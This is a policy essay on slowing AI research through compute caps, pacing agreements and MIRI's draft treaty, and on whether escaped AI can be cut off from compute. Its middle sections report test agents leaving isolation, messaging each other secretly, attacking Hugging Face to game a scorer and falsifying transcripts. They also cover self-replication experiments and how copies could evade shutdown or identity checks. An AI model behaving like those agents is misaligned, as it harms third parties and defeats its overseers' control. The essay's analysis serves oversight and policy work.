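Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The 0.7-power rule suggests a longer delay. A cut from 66 to 15 percent leaves 23 percent of the research compute, and 0.23 to the power 0.7 is 0.35, so research takes 2.8 times as long. An explosion that would have taken one year would then take 2.8 years, a delay of 22 months.

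This is nearly twice their figure, but the two need not match, because the rule gives only a speed and the delay also depends on how much research was left when the cap began. If the company would otherwise have finished in six and a half months, the delay is one year.

The rule also assumes that the company's total compute stays the same. Larsen and Dean would cap research at a share of that total, so the amount allowed rises as the total grows. If the company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, it grows 4.4-fold in 15 months, which is enough to cancel the cut from 66 to 15 percent. A capped company therefore always has as much research compute as it would have had 15 months earlier without the cap, so the cap can never set its research back by more than 15 months.

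| Time the research would take without a cap | Delay if total compute is constant | Delay if total compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 22 months | 10 months |
| 18 months | 33 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 66 months | 14 months |

With growing compute, the rule gives a delay of around a year across a wide range of assumptions, so Larsen and Dean's estimate looks reasonable.

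The estimate that a cap would slow research by a factor of 2.8 could still be too high. The 66 percent research share is hypothetical, and a company that starts with a smaller share would be slowed less. The exponent may also be lower than 0.7. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. The cap would then slow research by a factor of 2.1. If the company could also hide 6 percent of its total compute, the factor would be only 2.2 even with an exponent of 0.7.

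Smaller training runs provide a separate way to estimate the effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families. On logarithmic scales, a model's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with its training compute, and the line is about the same for both families. This implies that each year's improvements in algorithms are worth about a 3.5-fold increase in compute. Combined with 3.3-fold annual growth in chips, this means that a company whose training runs shrink 4.4-fold produces models about seven months behind schedule. This estimate assumes that algorithms improve as fast as before, but a cap on experiments should slow that improvement.

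A share cap might also partly undermine itself. The company in the example has 2.7 times as much compute for its customers after the reallocation. If it can sell that compute and buys more chips with the revenue, the same percentage cap allows it more research compute.

### Taxes, minimums and thresholds

One way to avoid this is to cap the amount of research compute instead of the share. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. Regulators would adjust all three as evidence came in.

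An absolute cap is much harsher on a growing company. If its research compute were fixed at 15 percent of the total compute it had on the first day, research it would otherwise have finished in a year would take about 4.4 years under the 0.7-power rule. This would give the company a strong incentive to look for chips outside the audit and to develop methods that need fewer chips.

felipecalerof wants the cap for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax for harms that grow gradually as AI improves and that society needs time to adapt to. With a tax, a company can give up its least promising experiments first, and regulators learn how much it will pay to keep the rest. But AI companies have a lot of money, and they may just pay the tax if they think the winner of the race will take most of the market.

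felipecalerof also opposes a simple pause. In felipecalerof's view, time is most valuable while AI is passing through the most dangerous levels of capability, and a pause that comes too early doesn't provide more of that time.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean also work, published four options for the United States, which its staff say came out of most of a week of brainstorming. Besides a temporary pause, one option would set minimums for other uses of compute instead of a maximum for capability research. A company might have to devote 70 percent of its compute to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Under the 0.7-power rule, cutting capability research from 66 to 5 percent of compute would make it about six times slower.

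This design would spare auditors from having to distinguish safety research from capability research. They would only check that the company published all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its competitors can read it the next day. But if some capability research were published this way, China could read it too.

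A third option would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei wants a similar waiting period, but of only 60 to 90 days. This option would lengthen an intelligence explosion and delay the point at which a misaligned AI could sabotage research on its successor. It wouldn't limit human researchers or their experiments.

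AI Futures Project's favourite option in principle is for the government to regulate risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government might require the risk of an existential catastrophe to stay below 1 percent a month. A company that used safer methods could then be allowed to go faster. But a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent a year, and nobody has shown that assessors could measure it that precisely. The project concedes that the judgements would be subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

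IFP's plan would put no pressure on companies to move resources until they crossed one of its thresholds for automated research. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today. The plan's 23 preparatory measures include a fully verifiable data centre and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

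This approach avoids imposing a cap that turns out to be unnecessary. But it depends on noticing the danger in time, which IFP's own evidence shows is hard. Anthropic's measurements suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Larsen and Dean's cap doesn't require settling that disagreement first.

### Would China catch up?

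The most common objection to capping American research is that Chinese companies would carry on at full speed. AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distill and worse American algorithms to steal.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of China's progress comes from following the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if it couldn't follow. Following lets Chinese companies distill American models, wait for proven methods, and buy training data a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk concludes that a limit on research compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

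The size of the compute advantage matters at least as much. Parrack puts the United States' advantage over China at nine to one, but a leading American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. ChinaTalk uses IFP's figure of 16 to one for the top companies. These numbers lead to very different results if the American company cuts research from 66 to 15 percent of its compute and the Chinese company keeps its share at 66 percent.

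| American compute advantage | Research compute after the cap, compared with the Chinese company | Research speed, compared with the Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 0.8 times | 0.85 times |
| 16 times | 3.6 times | 2.5 times |

With a 16-fold advantage, the American company would still do research much faster. With a 3.5-fold advantage, it would be slightly slower, and its lead would shrink unless the Chinese company also slowed because it had nothing new to copy. A cap of about 19 percent would keep the two even. If the government had a good estimate of the advantage, it could choose a cap that preserved the lead.

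Slowing down can also conflict with preventing theft. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If such measures work, China falls further behind, but its companies do more of their own research, so an American slowdown does less to slow them. Parrack sees a reason to slow down and spend some time on security first, because American laboratories can't yet protect their models from a determined government, and a lead that China can steal overnight isn't worth much.

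Parrack adds that a slower pace might delay a company less than it seems. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that avoided such setbacks by working more carefully could make up some of the lost time. But it would have to avoid many of them to make up for research that ran 2.8 times slower.

Politicians may reject a cap even if there is a good quantitative case for it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but Qian says the implicit one was that a bigger lead is always better. If so, no lead would be large enough to justify slowing down.

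### What companies have done without a law

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,300 people. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They didn't ask their employers to slow down immediately. IFP finds empirical support for the letter's claim that companies are close to automating their research, but considers its claims about the danger and about pacing as the remedy much harder to test.

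Two months later, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his own industry had to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

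Anthropic immediately committed to only the first of Amodei's three steps, giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Amodei warned that parts of this would be legally difficult without government help. The third is an agreement with authoritarian countries. None of this commits Anthropic to a particular share of compute, although the outside evaluators could do much of the auditing that VCAD requires.

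Some companies had already stopped part of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had halted the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. 80,000 Hours calls this an expensive decision of a kind AI companies almost never make. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

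OpenAI stopped again in late September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. This broader pause covered all other training, testing and tool use by the company's most capable models, and had no fixed end date. OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses were responses to accidents and security problems, and the August ones were short. Under the 0.7-power rule, a company would lose about as much progress in three weeks under a 15 percent cap as in two weeks with all research stopped. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its research, so the company probably lost less progress than that.

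Competition also limits how long a company will hold back. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

### After the pauses

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November, about eight weeks after OpenAI's second pause, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and was going public. The pauses didn't lead to a lasting slowdown in releases, whatever they achieved for security.

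Some of the monitoring survived. OpenAI brought in outside evaluators, whom Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded". It also published figures, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, on how its pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, had improved over time. The figures track perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI asked other companies to publish theirs and proposed the measure as a basis for pacing. The measure is harder to dispute than a judgement about which experiments count as safety research, but it leaves out improvements from reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI had paused in August.

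President Trump opposes both pacing and any binding regulation of AI, so Congress would probably have to override his veto to impose a binding cap. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats a total of 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

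Wiblin therefore looks for measures that both parties already support. He suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their models against theft by China before training more powerful ones. A company with poor security would have to stop training until it fixed the problem, though the rule would not limit anyone's share of research compute.

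## Can an AI that has escaped its developers be cut off from compute?

A cap on research compute works only while the developer controls the chips its AI runs on. The developer can lose that control in two ways. The AI may act without permission on the developer's own machines, in which case the developer can switch it off as soon as somebody notices. Or a copy of the AI may run on machines it has rented or broken into, where the developer can't switch it off.

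### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability, and it had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

Both barriers failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

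Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access in several clusters of machines. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended, but OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so its staff weren't trying to stop it. The timing suggests that switching off the agents would have stopped the attack.

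Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its network. Investigators then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored online. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the attackers.

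OpenAI's staff began containing the agents within hours. They shut down six processes the agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. They also blocked the test from running again and cut the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the models' parameters. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible and of models derived from it. Four days later it found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down.

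### Noticing took longer than switching off

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how much this mattered |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
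| 5 July | Agents had overloaded and taken over a software store | OpenAI took the store offline, tightened its rules and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on the internal network | OpenAI stopped the test and identified its agents the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

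OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, so even an instant shutdown that day would have come too late for Hugging Face. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Stopping the test then would have set back OpenAI's research a little, but a break-in at another company is much worse, so it makes sense to stop a test like this first and investigate afterwards. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs, so stopping the June run would have helped only if OpenAI had also held off further runs until it understood what had gone wrong.

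Better monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. It had left them out of the test, so a highly capable model was running with less protection than the models OpenAI sells.

Two other findings suggest that switching off an AI on its developer's machines could become harder. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained entries the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. A developer that relies on such records might not notice an attack. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Agents in that run also gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud system. They didn't stop anyone from shutting them down, but an AI that wanted to keep running could use that kind of access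 to interfere with a shutdown. The developer would then need a way to cut the power or the network without relying on the same computers.

### Can an AI set up a copy somewhere else?

A developer can stop an AI whose parameters have never left the developer's data centre, but loses that option once the AI copies itself to other machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the skills this copying would require. Its test suite, *RepliBench*, contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, which test whether a model can obtain money and computers, copy its parameters, start running elsewhere and keep running there.

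AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at setting themselves up on a new machine and keeping access to it.

AISI thought models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It tests each skill separately on simplified tasks, using simulated cloud and payment companies where it can. A real attempt would require a model to complete many of these tasks in sequence without anyone noticing. A model that passes every test might therefore still fail in practice, though one that fails them probably can't replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate.

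A newer experiment tested most of the process at once. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to break into a second computer and install a working AI model on it. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Released | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6 percent |
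| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81 percent |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33 percent |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent in nine months suggests that the later steps, which AISI had found hardest, soon became much easier. However, each target had one easy security flaw and no other defences. The percentages also leave out attempts in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers Opus 4.6 to 73 percent and GPT-5.4 to 15 percent.

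The researchers had Claude and GPT install Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copy themselves, because their own parameters are on their developers' servers. To escape, Claude would first have to get its parameters out of Anthropic's data centres. Slow outside connections, like those Plan A proposes, would make that much harder, and a developer can set these up without waiting for a treaty.

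Open-weight models have no comparable protection, since anyone can already download them. A small version of Qwen copied its own parameters in 33 percent of attempts. In a separate demonstration, researchers started it on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy setting up the next. The researchers had prepared all the machines and stopped the chain there.

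That is about 54 minutes per copy. Suppose defenders shut down 99 percent of 10,000 copies at once. If the remaining 100 doubled every 54 minutes, there would be 10,000 again after about six hours. The defenders would have to remove more than half the copies every 54 minutes to make the number fall.

Real copies would almost certainly spread more slowly. Most attempts by the small Qwen model failed even against easy targets, and each copy needed an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Few badly protected computers have such a chip, and a larger model would need several. This scarcity is probably the best natural defence against an escaped AI today. That defence would weaken if developers made capable models that ran on ordinary computers.

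There is less evidence on whether an AI would try to spread. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there is "not yet evidence" of models attempting it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers put them under pressure and gave them access to a cluster of computers. In the other, models told they would be replaced sometimes tried to copy their parameters to another server. The researchers created the pressure and the opportunity, so these results don't contradict AISI. A person could also deliberately release a self-copying AI, in which case its own inclinations would hardly matter.

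AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards but dropped that threshold in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that can't delay a release. Air and colleagues' results suggest both decisions were premature.

### What identity checks can and can't do

An AI that wanted to rent computers would need a cloud company to accept it as a customer. The company could make this harder by checking identities, a procedure banks call "know your customer" (KYC). It would ask for evidence of who is opening an account, such as an identity document, and compare it with other records. In 2025, *RepliBench* reported that models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass KYC checks. AISI later found that models did well at obtaining compute, but it used simplified tasks, so the result doesn't show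 how well a real company's checks would stop them.

Checks on cloud customers can be useful even if an AI gets past them, because the cloud company still has a record of the account, the payments and the machines, and can switch the machines off without anyone's permission. Investigators who trace an attack to a rented machine can contact the company that owns it. An AI on a stolen machine leaves no customer record, and the machine's owner may not know the AI is there.

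But checking who opened an account doesn't show who is using it now. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents used login details that real customers had accidentally exposed online. One agent also took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and worked from there. Even the strictest identity check wouldn't have stopped the agents, because the real customers could have passed it. To catch such intrusions, a company has to watch for sudden changes in how a customer uses its machines, which is harder than checking identity and raises privacy questions.

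Checks that apply only to large customers would also miss a small escaped AI. The American rule on cloud rentals announced in November, which is aimed mainly at Chinese companies, starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The small Qwen model ran on one chip. A lower limit would catch more escaped AIs, but cloud companies would have to check many more ordinary customers. If only some companies checked, an AI could go to the others. Identity checks are still worth having because they make renting harder and tracing easier, but they can't confine an AI that can hack.

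### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It covers three options: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing another AI to fight the first. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though these would usually be better if anyone knew which data centre to cut off.

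The internet has no central switch. One way to shut it down would be to stop the largest network companies from directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States, and the US government would have to control nearly all of them at once. Another would be to turn off the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more practical choice. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

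Governments could physically disconnect internet exchanges, where networks meet, and undersea cables, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting them all quickly enough to be useful is impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

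Any internet shutdown would do enormous harm to hospitals, banks, factories and emergency services that rely on it. At best, it would contain the AI. Copies would keep running on the machines they already occupied, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to organise the search. The worldwide blackout that the *Superintelligence 13* commenter imagined, with every computer off as well, would in theory stop the copies, but they would still be on the disks when people switched the computers back on.

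Delaney listed an electromagnetic pulse from a single nuclear explosion as one way to sabotage a rival country. Using pulses against an AI spread around the world would take far more weapons. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions.

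The data centres might survive the electromagnetic pulse. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the pulse's strength about tenfold, and nobody can be sure how much damage an attack would do without trying it. The power grid is more vulnerable, so an attack could leave people without electricity while the AI kept running on protected machines. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer's doubt that this option is viable seems justified.

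The remaining option is to use AI tools. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the machines running the rogue AI and use up their computing power on pointless calculations. The other kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

The hunter would have an important advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines and get past their defences. But a hunter capable enough to win might itself be hard to control, and tight restrictions might make it too weak. An off switch for the vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

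| Option | Could it be done? | Main cost | Would it remove the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the internet | Partly, and only with control of many organisations | Severe economic and human harm | No, it would only slow its spread |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Possibly, with up to hundreds of nuclear explosions | Ruined power grids and a risk of nuclear war | Uncertain |
| AI tools | Nobody has shown that they would work | A second AI that people might not control | Possibly |

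Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work but calls them highly speculative. None of the options is reliable, so he considers prevention essential. He also stresses planning. If governments and companies agreed beforehand who would disconnect which machines, they could respond quickly in many places without shutting everything down.

Such a plan must also cover how to find out whose AI it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need. In the Hugging Face case, even the company running the agents did not know they were involved until four days after the victim announced the attack.

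### An AI with a thousandth of the compute

An escaped AI would probably have far less compute than the laboratory that built it. Suppose it had a thousandth as much. For a laboratory with a site the size of Colossus 2, that would be about 1,200 H100s, which is still a lot of chips to rent or steal unnoticed. Under the 0.7-power rule, its research speed would be

0.001^0.7 = 0.0079

times the laboratory's, or about 125 times slower. An intelligence explosion that would have taken the laboratory a year would take the escaped AI about 125 years. A month after escaping, it would have made as much progress as the laboratory makes in about six hours.

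The rule is least reliable for compute cuts this large. The AI might be even slower than the rule predicts, because training a large model on chips scattered across the internet works poorly. But it could copy improvements that other people published, and it could acquire more chips. If it had a hundredth of the laboratory's compute, it would be only 25 times slower.

A shortage of compute is therefore a strong obstacle to an AI that has to improve itself before it becomes dangerous, but a much weaker one to an AI that is already dangerous, because running a finished model takes far less compute than creating a better one. With a thousandth of the chips, an AI can run only a thousandth as many copies, but each copy is as skilled as before. A thousandth of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would be 30, each able to steal data, disrupt services or deceive people.

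Even 30 may be more than an escaped AI needs. According to OpenAI, a single agent carried out the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face, though it could draw on information that others had shared. The agents didn't have to design a better model first.

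## How does this compare with restricting the building of more powerful AI?

Cutting off an escaped AI's compute won't prevent a disaster that the AI can cause with a few dozen chips. The alternative is to make sure nobody trains such an AI. MIRI had adopted this aim by 2024, when it put persuading governments ahead of its technical research on alignment. It wants the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable general models. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how governments might do this. They would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology for restricting dangerous AI in every country, and later use it for a coordinated halt.

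### MIRI's proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, call the draft's numbers best guesses.

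The central rule would limit how many operations a developer may use to train a model. It would forbid training with more than 10^24 operations, require permission for training with between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave training below 10^22 unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train one further.

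To get permission, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The developer may use only methods from an approved list. This also helps the inspectors catch forbidden research, because an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would be evidence of it.

The chip rules apply to any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Companies still own their chips and can use them remotely, but inspectors watch the facilities continuously, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction,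 so an owner can't hide a chip by reporting it broken. Monitors also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and the Executive Council may cap annual production.

The agreement also restricts research into making general AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training over many small sites, and designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, may continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that only hundreds of them are critical. Members would offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation.

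Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member may sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The member has to announce what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. This provision is close to the airstrike clause Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, and also applies to countries outside the agreement. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but first it has to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

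The draft's most serious weakness is that the two countries most able to build superintelligence could block inspections of their own sites. A country has to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. The United States and China are initially the council's only members, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres, while other countries could not. A veto would look suspicious, though, and both countries would still have their own spies.

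### The two approaches side by side

| | Limiting an AI's compute | Forbidding more powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During a race, or once self-improvement or an escape has begun | Before anyone trains the dangerous model |
| What people must detect | Self-improvement, a breach of a cap, or an escaped copy | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, large training runs and forbidden research |
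| What happens if it fails | A dangerous AI may already be running | A hidden or openly defiant project still has to train one |
| Who must agree | One government for a research cap, two for MACD, nobody for sabotage | The United States and China, then nearly every other country |
| Benefits lost | Some months or years of progress | New general models, perhaps for decades |
| How long it lasts | Usually months or a few years | Until people can build superintelligence safely |

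A government can cap research at its own companies, and the cap slows them even if other countries refuse to join. A halt by one country achieves much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

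The two approaches also differ in the harm a mistake can do. A company can quickly undo an unnecessary cap, but an unnecessary halt could deprive people of better medicines and other benefits for a generation. But a cap that comes too late may achieve nothing, whereas if a member breaks a halt, the others still have some time to act, because the violator must first gather chips and train a model.

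### Knowing where the chips are

Both approaches begin with finding the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans that would halt or restrict AI, including MAIM, the proposal for mutual threats of sabotage. Every plan requires substantial control over compute, whether governments track chips, monitor data centres or limit manufacturing.

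They also list 35 measures and rate how ready the technology is. By their ratings, 15 face no technical obstacle. Authorities could already follow chip shipments, inspect data centres and confirm that a chip factory has shut down. Another eight have no working prototype or lack important details, including chips that securely report their own location and restrictions on consumer computers. The ratings don't measure political feasibility, so spying and keeping track of key researchers also rate highly.

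The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the slowdown enforced by MACD, would start much like MIRI's halt. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, explains that the two governments spend the first year declaring their chips and inspecting each other's data centres. They pause all new training but let existing models run. Research starts again after about a year, whereas MIRI's agreement keeps it restricted.

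Hidden chips are more dangerous under a halt because the approved models barely improve, so even a slow hidden project would eventually overtake them. Plan A can tolerate some hidden compute because its approved projects keep improving and should stay well ahead. Its first-year accounting covers every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which is 175 times MIRI's limit. A company just below that threshold could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in a year, or 90 times what MIRI would allow for one model.

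A government that hasn't chosen between the two approaches could start with the work they share. Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their agreement in stages, beginning with joint declarations, voluntary chip tracking and research on verification. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs would come next, followed by binding limits.

### Stopping before the dangerous AI exists

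The best argument for restriction is that every later measure requires people to act faster than the AI. OpenAI needed nine days to discover that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. In the experiment with the small Qwen model, each new copy took less than an hour. An AI smarter than its overseers could also mislead them, and might use the time gained to find more computers.

Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Before the dangerous model exists, inspectors are monitoring people, who must buy thousands of chips and train on them for weeks or months. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

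A commenter under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives another reason to stop early. They doubt that millions of expert-level AIs could work until 2040 under Plan A without somebody producing superintelligence, which they would expect within a few years. Halting well below expert level would avoid the need to hold back AIs that could do the remaining research themselves.

But it may already be too late for the simplest version of the halt, which would limit new training but leave existing models in use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that the models of the time could speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's own index, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

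A halt that began now would also need rules about what existing models may do. The research ban would forbid a company from using Claude to design a better model, but to enforce this, somebody would have to examine how the company used Claude. The job logs and audits that Larsen and Dean propose for a research cap could help. A halt would therefore need some of the same tools as slowing AI.

### When a few chips are enough

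A compute limit depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of compute, which may stop being true if researchers keep finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
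|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days. That alone shouldn't be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. But the margin would not last. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^26 today. The hidden site could then train a model in 12 days that is as capable as one that would now take it three years.

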